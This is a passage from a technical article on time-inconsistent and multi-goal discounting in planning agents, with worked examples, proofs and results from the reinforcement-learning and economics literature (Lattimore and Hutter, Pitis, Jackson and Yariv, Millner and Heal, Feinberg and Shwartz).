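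A longer window doesn't help the first agent. With a window of 1,000 steps, it always plans to collect at the end of the window, which moves forward with each step, so it never collects. An agent with a fixed deadline and ten chances to collect waits for the tenth and gets 10/11. Discounting inside the window can also help. With a two-step window and γ = 0.9, the agent waits twice, then compares 0.75 for collecting now with 0.72 for collecting at the next step, and collects.

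Hutter's immortal agent waits forever because it gives all times equal weight. The agent here also waits forever, even though it looks only two steps ahead, so a short planning horizon does not prevent endless delay.

Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare in game-playing programs that plan over a moving window, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

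*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation in which an agent procrastinated in this way. The agent had an exact model of its environment and planned by searching through possible sequences of actions. At each step it could take 4 points or move along a six-step route to 1,000 points, and taking the 4 points sent it back to the start of the route.

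At one setting of the hyperbolic curve, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 points now and start on the route next, so it never started the route. Over 200 steps it earned 792 points, while an agent that always followed the route earned 33,000. With exponential discounting, the agent never broke a plan at any value of γ that Lamont and colleagues tried. With power discounting, it took the small reward for about 100 steps and gradually switched to the route, also without breaking a plan.

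The simulation is better evidence for the pattern than for when it occurs. An exact planner with that hyperbolic setting would gain more, by the published formula, if it started on the route immediately. The agent was perfectly consistent in this environment at every other hyperbolic setting that Lamont and colleagues tried. A rule that fails Lattimore and Hutter's test will make an agent change its plan in some environment, but not necessarily in the one where it acts.

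### The cost of being nearly consistent

Real programs round their numbers and cut off their calculations, so their weights are rarely an exact rescaling. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much this can cost. They define the loss, or regret, by the original weights, as the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does when each self follows its own weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

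loss ≤ ε + Δ(0,1) + Δ(1,2) + … + Δ(T−1,T)

Here Δ(k,k+1) is the total difference between the weights of two successive selves over all the steps still ahead of both. T is a step after which no way of acting can earn more than a small amount ε, measured by the original weights.

Rounding errors change the weights only slightly, so they can cause only a small loss. Limiting how many steps an exponential agent looks ahead can also cause only a small loss, as long as the limit is large enough. With γ = 0.9, the maximum total reward over an unlimited future is 10. The bound on the loss is less than 0.06 for a look-ahead of 50 steps, but more than 2 for a look-ahead of 10 steps, which is a much weaker guarantee.

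The bound gives no useful guarantee for the agent with the undiscounted two-step window. Each time the agent moves on, a step that had no weight gains full weight, so the bound is at least 1. The actual loss, measured with the first self's weights, is 2/3, which is the reward the first self planned to collect.

The formula's bound on the loss can't be improved much in general, because Lattimore and Hutter construct environments in which the loss comes very close to it. Each self in these environments gives no weight to the current step's reward, so it prefers to wait one more step for a slightly better income, and the agent ends up with nothing that its first self valued.

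### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

If an agent's weights will change, there is more than one reasonable meaning of "the best policy". Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three:

- A naive agent makes the best plan by its present weights, takes the first step, and then plans again. It ignores the fact that it may not follow the plan.
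- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will really do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.
- A resolute agent makes the best plan by its original weights and sticks to it.

One example of the difference is an agent that can buy a gym membership for 1 point or go home. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, which loses it 16 points and gains it 30 points at the following step, or it can still go home. The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t).

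At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 points for going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

| Agent | What it does | Value by the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys the membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home without buying | 0 |
| Resolute | Buys the membership and exercises | 1 |

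With exponential discounting, the three definitions give the same policies. The full plan has value −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ), which is positive only if −16 + 30γ, the value of exercising once the agent has the membership, is positive. So an exponential agent that buys the membership in order to exercise will go on to exercise.

The sophisticated agent does better than the naive one here, but to exercise it needs a commitment as well as foresight. A commitment is a device that makes the agent's later decision follow its earlier plan. Suppose the gym imposes a penalty of slightly more than 1 point for going home. The agent will then prefer to exercise when the time comes, so it buys the membership and never incurs the penalty. A time-inconsistent agent may be willing to give up some reward to remove an option, whereas the agents in the previous section often benefited from keeping options open.

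Strotz called this the strategy of precommitment and saw it in ordinary life. For example, Strotz chose to receive an annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this earned less interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a retirement scheme that takes money from each pay cheque and requires a month's notice to leave. Strotz thought that people don't precommit more because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they also give things up to keep their choices open.

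A resolute agent doesn't need a penalty, because it in effect keeps the weights it originally gave each date, which makes its discounting consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's test. But it must keep track of time. Skalse and Abate show that it may have to act differently in the same state depending on when it gets there, so a stationary policy isn't always enough. In problems that are certain to end, naive and sophisticated agents can always use a stationary policy.

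Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to be resolute. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued that a plan can give an agent a reason to act even against its present preferences. The hardest case for Gauthier and McClennen is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before the time comes to drink, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Gauthier and McClennen hold that an agent that did well to adopt the plan should drink. Many people find this absurd, because by then drinking would only make the agent ill.

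The gym is a less awkward case because the later self's action does produce the benefit. But exercising is still a mistake by the weights the agent has when it reaches the gym, and nothing in the mathematics shows why the first self's weights should count for more.

*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that recorded both what its human subjects chose and how they valued the choices. Most were naive or resolute, with the naive slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated.

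The differences also matter when inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. An agent that never buys a gym membership may place no value on fitness, or it may value fitness but expect to give up. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited observations. If an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its behaviour may not reveal enough about its rewards to identify the best policy for them under exponential discounting.

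### A game between successive selves

We can find a sophisticated policy by treating the agent's selves as players in a game. Each player chooses the action at its own step and scores the whole sequence of rewards by its own weights. If the game has a last step, we work backwards from it. In the gym example, the later self will go home, so the first self compares buying and then going home, worth −1, with going home at once, worth 0.

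The solution is what game theorists call a subgame perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no self, in any situation that could arise, would do better by changing its own action while the others keep to the policy. The selves could agree to such a policy in advance, and none would later have a reason to break the agreement.

A game without a last step can't be solved backwards directly, because there is no last step to start from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy still exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and rewards in the very distant future add almost nothing to any self's total. They cut the game off at later and later steps, solve each shortened game backwards, and show that some of these solutions, taken in order, converge to an equilibrium policy for the full game.

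There may be no compromise set of weights for which an equilibrium policy is best. Imagine that a coin toss sends the agent either to the ordinary gym or to the one with the penalty. The sophisticated agent goes home at the start if sent to the ordinary gym, but exercises if sent to the one with the penalty. Exercising brings the same rewards at both gyms, and so does going home at the start, so no single set of weights could rank exercising below going home at one gym and above it at the other. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of environments to prove the general point.

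The game also keeps the agent with the two-step window from delaying forever. Suppose it collects at every odd-numbered step and waits at every even-numbered one. No self then gains by changing its action. At step 1, the agent knows it will wait at step 2 and can't see as far as step 3, so it takes the 1/2 now. If it reached step 2, it would wait because it would expect to collect 3/4 at step 3.

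But collecting at every even-numbered step is also an equilibrium, and it earns 2/3 instead of 1/2. Here the first self can choose the better equilibrium by waiting, because it moves first. In general, different equilibria can suit different selves, and Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little research on how the selves should choose among them. A sophisticated agent also has to know exactly how its weights will change at every future step. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that it is better to avoid the problem by using time-consistent discounting from the start.

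## Adding up goals that have different discount factors

An agent can break its own plans even when each of its goals has a constant discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that spends each day either working or playing. A day of play is worth 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, so playing tomorrow is worth half as much as playing today. A day of work is worth 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9, so working tomorrow is worth almost as much as working today. The agent scores a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

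| Plan | From play | From work | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. Judged from today, playing today is worth 0.5 and working today 0.3. Playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow 0.27, and working is also worth more on every later day.

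When the agent plans again the next day, play is once more worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest value of the four plans. On every day, the agent's future rewards are worth 1.00, when they would have been worth 3.00 if it always worked.

The result is the same for any reward for work between 0 and 0.5. The agent prefers to play today and to work on all sufficiently distant days, so it always plans to work later and never does.

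Foresight doesn't necessarily help. If there is a last day, a sophisticated agent knows that it will play on that day. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, so the agent makes the same comparison of 0.5 with 0.3 on every earlier day, and plays throughout. If there is no last day and the agent remembers what it did before, its selves could follow the rule "work if every earlier self has worked, and otherwise play". Any self that broke this rule would get 1.00 instead of 3.00.

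The plan worth 3.20 also requires memory. The agent is always in the same state, so a stationary policy can't treat the first day differently from the second. The best stationary policy is to work every day, which is worth 3.00.

### Two consistent goals with a present-biased sum

The same problem appears when two goals reward the same thing and differ only in their discount factors. Suppose the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent gives the goals equal weight. It then weights a reward t steps away by the average of 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ.

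| Steps away | 0.5ᵗ | 0.9ᵗ | Average | Average divided by the one a step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

The last column rises from 0.70 towards 0.9, whereas a single discount factor would give the same number in every row. It rises because the weights of the goal with the lower discount factor shrink faster, leaving mostly those of the other goal. The agent therefore discounts a delay more steeply in the near future than in the distant future, which economists call present bias. It prefers 10 points now to 13 points at the next step, because the 13 points are worth only 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 now. If both rewards are two steps further away, it prefers the 13 points, which are then worth 5.6, compared with 5.3 for the 10 points.

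Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if goals value each reward alike and at least two of them have different discount factors and positive weights, their weighted sum is always present-biased. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give a reward t steps away is exactly 1/(1+t), which is a hyperbolic curve. An observer can't tell from the choices of an agent with this curve alone whether it has one hyperbolic goal or many exponential ones.

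### Why the goals have to be added

A designer might blame the addition and look for another way to combine the goals. Pitis asks which methods of combining goals would meet four conditions, or axioms:

- **Expected utility.** The agent ranks possible futures, and lotteries over them, without contradicting itself. Mixing the same third possibility into two lotteries doesn't change which one it prefers, and neither does a small enough change in the probabilities.
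- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent is time consistent, so taking an action doesn't change how it ranks the plans for afterwards.
- **Pareto indifference.** If two futures are equally good by every separate goal, they are equally good overall.
- **Technical conditions.** The method must work for any set of goals that meet the first two conditions, including conflicting goals with different discount factors. Each goal must also be able to affect the overall ranking.

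The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that expected utility and Pareto indifference are enough to force addition. If V₁ and V₂ are the values of a future by two goals, and V_Σ is its overall value, then

V_Σ = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

where c is a constant and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights.

By Pareto indifference, two futures with the same V₁ and the same V₂ must have the same overall value, so V_Σ can depend only on V₁ and V₂. Under expected utility, the value of a fifty-fifty lottery is halfway between the values of its two outcomes, whether measured by V₁, V₂ or V_Σ. V_Σ can meet both conditions only if it is a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂, plus a constant.

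Harsanyi's theorem lets the designer choose the weights, but they must be the same in every state. It also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, so it can fail if the goals belong to people with different beliefs about what will happen.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that no method can meet all four conditions. The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways.

Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply that the value of a plan is its immediate reward plus a discount factor times its value from the next step on. This is true of each goal, with factors γ₁ and γ₂, and of the overall ranking, with its own factor γ_Σ.

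Suppose two plans start with the same action, so their immediate rewards cancel when we compare them. Let D₁ be the difference between the plans' values under goal 1, judged from the next step, and D₂ the corresponding difference under goal 2.

1. Discount each goal's difference by its own factor and then add. Judged from now, the overall difference is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
2. Add the differences at the next step and then discount the total. Judged from now, the overall difference is γ_Σ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).
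3. Both expressions describe the same difference, so they must be equal.
4. Choose two plans that are equally good by goal 2 but not by goal 1. Then D₂ is zero, and what remains is w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ.
5. Choose two plans that are equally good by goal 1 but not by goal 2. This gives w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_Σ.
6. Neither weight is zero, because each goal can affect the ranking. So γ₁ = γ_Σ = γ₂.

The goals must therefore share a discount factor, but the technical conditions allow goals that don't.

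Lotteries provide suitable pairs of plans for steps 4 and 5. Suppose three plans rank in one order by goal 1 and in the opposite order by goal 2. Then some lottery between the top and bottom plans is as good as the middle plan by goal 2. The odds that would make them equally good by goal 1 are generally different, so this lottery and the middle plan are generally not equally good by goal 1.

The agent that works or plays shows why γ_Σ can't exist. It can play or work tomorrow, and its later actions are the same either way. The value of playing minus the value of working is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 when judged tomorrow, but 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02 when judged today. Multiplying 0.2 by a positive discount factor can't give a negative number, so no γ_Σ can produce both values.

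### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem holds for every choice of fixed weights. It also holds for discount factors that vary with the state and action, so making γ_Σ depend on the situation doesn't avoid it. However, the theorem doesn't rule out several other possibilities.

Goals with equal discount factors can be added without inconsistency, however much they conflict. If both factors in the example were 0.9, the agent would plan to play every day instead of working, and would do so, because play's value of 0.5 is always more than work's 0.3. In the original example, the agent had a reason to work only because the work goal had a longer horizon.

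An agent with unequal discount factors may also never face a choice that exposes the problem. If work paid 0.6, for example, the agent would prefer it today and on every later day. The theorem shows that a method with fixed weights fails for some goals and some choices, but not how often an agent will face them.

The theorem also assumes that the overall ranking of possible futures doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The agent ranks futures starting from a state, with no record of how it reached that state, so this assumption is built into the setup rather than stated as one of the four axioms. Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting the weights depend on history, which makes the combined reward non-Markovian even though each separate reward is Markovian.

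Pitis extends the result to policies that choose actions at random but favour those with higher values, and mentions language models as an example. Pitis justifies this extension on practical grounds, since choosing at random can itself be irrational. The extension applies to a language model only if the model's behaviour comes from adding values with different discount factors, which is hard to establish from outside.

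### The same result in economics

Economists met this problem when studying households and governments, whose members differ in patience. In the 1960s Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein noted that it is hard to find one discount rate for such a group. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, proved that a group's preferences can respect unanimity, not depend on the past and be time consistent only under strict conditions. If the preferences must also be stationary, meaning that delaying two options by the same amount never changes their ranking, all the members must have the same constant discount rate.

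Jackson and Yariv's main theorem is about groups that share a single stream of consumption, much as an agent's goals share a single sequence of actions. The theorem covers any sufficiently smooth way of scoring streams, not only adding up the members' values, as long as a stream ranks higher if every member prefers it. They prove that if the members' discount factors differ, a time-consistent score must use one member's discount factor and ignore everyone with a different one. They call such a score dictatorial.

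The proof shows what is wrong with the obvious compromise of using a discount factor somewhere in the middle. Suppose two goals reward the same thing, with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent uses 0.7. It is offered a deal that gains 48 points immediately, loses 140 at the next step and gains 100 at the step after that. The deal is worth 3 points under each goal's own factor but −1 point at 0.7, so the agent rejects a deal that both goals favor.

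| Discount factor | Now | Next step | Step after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +48 | −70 | +25 | +3 |
| 0.9 | +48 | −126 | +81 | +3 |
| 0.7 | +48 | −98 | +49 | −1 |

The agent refuses an offer that is good according to both of its goals. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such an offer for any compromise discount factor between the lowest and highest.

"Dictatorial" has a weaker meaning here than it usually does in voting theory. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that a rule of always following the member with the median discount factor would count as dictatorial, even though the median member differs from group to group.

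Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv describe three voters with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, who choose between a steady income and two ways of changing it:

| Option | Change over three steps | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| C | +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. An agent that chose between each pair of plans by a majority vote of its goals could keep switching from A to B to C and back to A without any time passing.

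### Human planners in the laboratory

The 2011 version of Jackson and Yariv's paper also reports an experiment in which 60 people acted as "social planners" and chose between payoffs for groups of three. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and each group member's discount factor determined how much money each colour was worth to them. A member with a factor of 0.9, for example, got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Most planners saw only the resulting payoffs, but those in control sessions that showed the tokens made much the same choices.

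One pair of choices involved members with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third member whose payoff never changed:

| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

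A planner who wants the highest total takes the 105 tokens when choosing between periods 1 and 2, but the 160 tokens when choosing between periods 2 and 3. More than a third of the planners did this. Across all such pairs, 75% of the planners were present-biased, and only one of the 60 was time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. About a third chose as if only the total mattered, while the others also gave some weight to equality. Jackson and Yariv later published the experiment in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) and the theorem in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015).

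The experiment is good evidence that people who choose for a group whose members differ in patience don't apply a single discount factor, but poor evidence that they would break a plan. Millner and Heal (2018) object in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that every planner made one-off choices between fixed options. To test time consistency, an experimenter would have to let a planner choose between streams, pay out the first period of the chosen one, and then ask the planner to choose again between what remains of each.

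### Millner and Heal's reply

Millner and Heal make a similar objection to the impossibility theorem itself. They separate three properties that are easy to confuse:

- **Time consistency.** As before, a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- **Time invariance.** The agent ranks sequences of future rewards in the same way whatever the date.
- **Stationarity.** At any one moment, postponing two options by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

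Any two of these properties imply the third. A sum of goals with different discount factors can't be stationary, as the choice between 10 and 13 points showed, so it must lack either time consistency or time invariance. If the agent gives up time invariance, so that its preferences may change with the date, it can take account of every goal and still keep its plans. Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" to mean stationarity and time invariance together.

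For this to work, the weights have to change in a particular way. Seen from today, goal i contributes its value tomorrow multiplied by wᵢγᵢ. The agent will rank tomorrow's plans in the same way tomorrow if its new weights are proportional to those products. After t steps, the weight on each goal must therefore be proportional to

wᵢ × γᵢᵗ

where wᵢ is its original weight. Millner and Heal prove that no other weights make the sum time consistent.

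With these weights, the agent that works or plays does what it planned:

| Day | Play's share of the weight | Weighted value of playing that day | Weighted value of working that day | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 | Play |
| 1 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.27 | Work |
| 2 | 24% | 0.125 | 0.243 | Work |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.0005 | 0.105 | Work |

The agent in the previous section that faced a constant but unknown risk uses the same formula to update its beliefs, but it updates because it has learned something from surviving. The agent that works or plays has learned nothing and changes its weights only to stay consistent with its original judgement.

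Millner and Heal give an example in which this faithfulness seems fair. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada is impatient and spends her share quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences would look only at the future and take some of Bertha's savings to give the twins equal amounts again. A time-consistent planner would let Bertha keep her savings, and Millner and Heal expect most people to side with her.

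In this case, the changing weights lead to the same choices as fixed weights on each twin's total satisfaction since the inheritance, discounted back to that date. Ada counts for less at 70 because at the time of the inheritance she valued her later years less, and she has already had the early spending she preferred. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, likewise argues that a group's decisions should take account of the past, even if an individual's should not.

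In Millner and Heal's other example, a country finds an oil field that will last for generations, and the citizens alive at each time decide how much to extract. The citizens change over time, and nobody has a special reason to follow the first generation's judgement. Millner and Heal think time invariance better describes what would happen in this case, though they don't claim that it would be right.

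Millner and Heal also find some support for their view in a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues. A model in which each household has a single discount factor and fixed weights clearly fails to fit the data. A model in which the members have different discount factors and the weights change as the formula requires fits much better. Adams and colleagues took the different discount factors as a source of time inconsistency, but such a household is consistent by Millner and Heal's definition.

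### Which premise a designer can drop

If a designer adds up goals with different discount factors and lets the agent replan at every step, the agent loses time consistency by default. Time consistency is the most dangerous premise to drop, because without it the agent can end up playing forever.

Dropping expected utility doesn't reliably solve the problem. Pakhnin describes a result by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique that a group sharing a stream of consumption can have stationary preferences if it judges each stream by the member who values it least. But a similar rule fails for the agent that works or plays. Suppose it maximises the lower of its two totals. If it works today, its total from play can't exceed 0.5. If it plays for ten days and then works, both totals are above 0.99, so it plays today. The same reasoning applies every day, so it never works, and its total from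 work is zero, the lowest possible score under its own rule.

The designer can more easily relax the unanimity requirement. The offer of 48 points now, −140 next and +100 after that is good by both goals today. By tomorrow the 48 points are in the past, and what remains is bad by both goals, so an agent that refuses the offer goes against only its present preferences. Pakhnin describes work by Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke that makes this idea precise. They require a planner to follow a unanimous preference only if every generation shares it, including future ones. If everyone values consumption in the same way, the planner can use any constant discount factor above that of the least patient person. If people value it differently, a factor above that of the most patient person is enough.

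A designer can combine goals like work and play by using one discount factor above 0.9 for everything. The designer then has to set the rewards again, because otherwise the agent will choose play, with a reward of 0.5, over work, with a reward of 0.3, every day. This is reasonable if the original discount factors were only a convenient way to make some tasks urgent, but harder to justify if they represent what different people want. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists such differences in time preference as an open challenge for systems that serve several agents.

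The remaining option is to drop time invariance and let the weights change with the date. Unlike using a single discount factor, this keeps each goal's own discounting, and the agent carries out the plan that was best at the start. This is easy for a machine to do. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that the agent only needs to keep track of the current state and the number of steps since it started.

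The drawback is that goals with short horizons lose their influence over time. Suppose that on day 20 the agent gets an unexpected chance to earn 100 points from play. With the changing weights, those points are worth about 0.0001, while an ordinary day of work is worth 0.036, so the agent goes to work. If the short-horizon goal is to answer users' requests promptly, the agent will give those requests almost no weight by then.

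Changing weights therefore suit an agent with a single project and a meaningful starting date, such as a robot that has a month to build something. An assistant that runs indefinitely and must treat today's requests as seriously as last month's is better off with one discount factor for all its goals. An agent with changing weights must also keep track of its starting date through interruptions. If the agent that works or plays restarts every night and loses its count of the days, it will give both goals equal weight each morning and play again.

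## The best plan for goals with different discount factors

An agent that adds up goals with different discount factors may break its plans if it keeps making new ones. Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, studied the best plan for an agent that instead makes one plan at the start and keeps to it, when there are finitely many states and actions. They proved that there may be no stationary policy, even a randomized one, that does nearly as well as this plan. But there is always a best plan that depends only on the current state and the date, and it stops depending on the date after a finite number of steps.

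A stationary policy can be worse than a plan that changes over time. For the agent that works or plays, with discount factors of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, the best plan is to play once and then always work, which is worth 3.20 points. A stationary policy must play with the same probability p every day, which is worth 3 − 2p points, so it can't earn more than 3.00 points even by choosing at random.

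*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) explains why the agent needs to know the date but doesn't need to remember its past actions. Dividing the weight of every reward on day n by 0.9ⁿ, the discount on work, makes work worth 0.3 every day, while play is worth 0.5 on day 0, 0.28 on day 1, 0.15 on day 2 and so on. The result is an ordinary decision process with a single discount factor of 0.9, in which the reward for play shrinks over time. Such a process always has a best policy that never randomises and depends only on the state, which here includes the date.

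### How the most patient goal takes over

The goals are numbered from the longest time horizon to the shortest, so γ₁ is the largest discount factor. At every step, the weight of each later goal k relative to goal 1 is multiplied by γₖ/γ₁, which is less than 1. After enough steps, even the smallest mistake on goal 1 outweighs any possible gain on the other goals.

Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, give a formula for a step by which this must have happened:

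N₁ = the smallest n for which ε₁ > (γ₂/γ₁)ⁿR₂ + (γ₃/γ₁)ⁿR₃ + …

Here ε₁ is the smallest amount by which a single suboptimal action for goal 1 can reduce that goal's total, if every later action is optimal for it. Rₖ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals for goal k, in the state where that difference is largest.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best plan makes a mistake on goal 1 at step N₁ or later. If the agent switched to goal 1's best policy at that point, goal 1 would gain at least ε₁. The other goals together would lose at most the sum on the right, which is smaller. The switch would therefore improve the plan, so it can't have been the best one.

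For the agent that works or plays, a day of play sets the work goal back by 0.3, so ε₁ is 0.3. The play goal's total ranges from 0 to 1, so R₂ is 1. The ratio (0.5/0.9)ⁿ is 0.309 when n is 2 and 0.171 when n is 3, so N₁ is 3.

In fact, the agent should stop playing after day 0. The formula gives a later date because it assumes one choice could change the play goal's whole total, but a single day's choice changes it by at most 0.5 points. An N that is too large doesn't make the plan worse, but the agent has to plan more steps individually.

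### Computing the plan

Carmon and Shwartz extend Feinberg and Shwartz's algorithm for finding the best plan. For a finite list of goals, it works as follows:

1. Order the goals by discount factor, with the most patient first.
2. For the first goal, find every action that is best for it in each state. Calculate N₁, or any number that is at least as large.
3. If only one action is left in each state, use this number as N. Otherwise, discard the actions that aren't best for the first goal and repeat step 2 for the next goal. Continue until each state has one action left or there are no more goals. N can only stay the same or rise from one round to the next.
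4. Choose a stationary policy from the remaining actions, for use from step N onwards.
5. Plan the first N steps by working backwards from step N, treating the value of the stationary policy from there on as a final reward.
6. Follow the plan for N steps and then the stationary policy.

In the example, only work remains after the first round, and N is 3. Reasoning backwards from day 3, the agent finds that it should play on day 0 and work on days 1 and 2.

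Less patient goals can still break ties. Suppose the agent can also work with music on, which still earns the work goal 0.3 points and also earns the play goal 0.1. Both ways of working remain after the first round, but only working with music remains after the second. So after its one day of play, the agent works with music every day.

Carmon and Shwartz developed their version for a single reward whose weights are an infinite sum of exponential curves. They prove that the agent needs at most 2S − 1 rounds, where S is the number of states, even though there are infinitely many curves. If two stationary policies have equal values at that many different discount factors, they have equal values at every discount factor, so further rounds can't distinguish between them.

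### How long the takeover takes

The takeover is slower when the discount factors are closer together. The next table keeps work's discount factor at 0.9 and changes the one for play:

| Discount factor for play | Days of play before the agent works for good | N₁ from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.89 | 46 | 244 |

With a factor of 0.9 for both goals, the agent would play forever. A difference of 0.01 is enough to make it stop eventually.

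Raising the reward for play only delays the switch to work. With the original discount factors, each tenfold increase adds about four days of play. If a day of play earned 500 points, more than 1,600 times as much as a day of work, the agent would play for 13 days and then work forever.

The takeover is also slow if the patient goal has little at stake. Suppose a day of play earns the work goal 0.299 points, only 0.001 less than a day of work. The agent then plays for 11 days before it works for good. If play earned the work goal the full 0.3 points, the two would tie and the agent would play forever. Changing the work goal's discount factor wouldn't break this tie, because play and work would earn that goal the same total at every discount factor. Other ties hold only at particular discount factors. Carmon points out that a designer could break one of those by changing the patient goal's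 discount factor very slightly, but that N would then be very large. N grows without limit as the change gets smaller.

### Short-horizon goals that keep recurring

A short-horizon goal can recur forever, as when a robot receives a new parcel every day. After step N, the best plan favors the goal with the highest discount factor whenever it conflicts with such a recurring goal, no matter how little is at stake for the goal it favors.

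This can happen even when one plan would satisfy both goals. Suppose the delivery robot from the first section gets a new parcel and a new recharging task every six steps, with the same deadlines as before. It earns one point for each task it finishes on time, with a discount factor of 0.9 for deliveries and 0.99 for recharging. Delivering first still meets both deadlines every round, while recharging first makes the parcel late but finishes the recharging four steps sooner.

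| Round | Value of delivering on time | Value of recharging sooner | Best first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.039 | Deliver |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.034 | Deliver |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.030 | Deliver |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0286 | Recharge |

From the sixth round onwards, the robot recharges first and delivers every parcel late. It is still following the plan that was best from the start by the sum of its two goals.

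Whether the plan is sensible depends on what the discount factors represent. A single discount factor can represent a constant chance that everything ends. Shwartz shows in *Death and Discounting* that a sum of goals with different discount factors describes a process with partial information, and that it is generally wrong to treat two discount factors as two projects that end at different random times.

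Suppose that each day the play goal has a 50% chance of ending for good and the work goal has a 10% chance. If the agent can see which goals are still active, it should play until the play goal ends and then work, which earns 3.45 points on average. If it can't see this, it must choose what to do based only on the date, and its best plan is to play once and then work, which earns 3.20 points on average. Maximizing the sum of the discounted goals gives the second plan.

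The delivery robot likewise acts as though deliveries had probably stopped mattering by the sixth round and it could not check whether they had. This describes the robot poorly, because it can see new orders arriving.

### Setting a minimum for each goal

A designer might try to protect a short-horizon goal by requiring a minimum total reward for it. In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995), Feinberg and Shwartz study problems in which the objective and the constraints can all have different discount factors. They prove that if at least one policy meets the constraints, there is a best one that, from some step onward, is stationary and doesn't randomise. Before that step it may have to randomise, but the number of extra actions this adds can't exceed the number of constraints.

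For example, suppose the agent must earn at least 0.6 points from play and then as many as possible from work. Playing on day 0 earns 0.5 points. The agent can earn the remaining 0.1 with the smallest loss of work points by playing on day 1 with a probability of 0.4. With one constraint, the agent has to randomise only once.

| Policy | Total from play | Total from work |
|---|---|---|
| Play on day 0, play on day 1 with probability 0.4, then work | 0.60 | 2.59 |
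| Play on days 0 and 2, and work on all other days | 0.63 | 2.46 |
| Play with probability 0.6 every day | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 |

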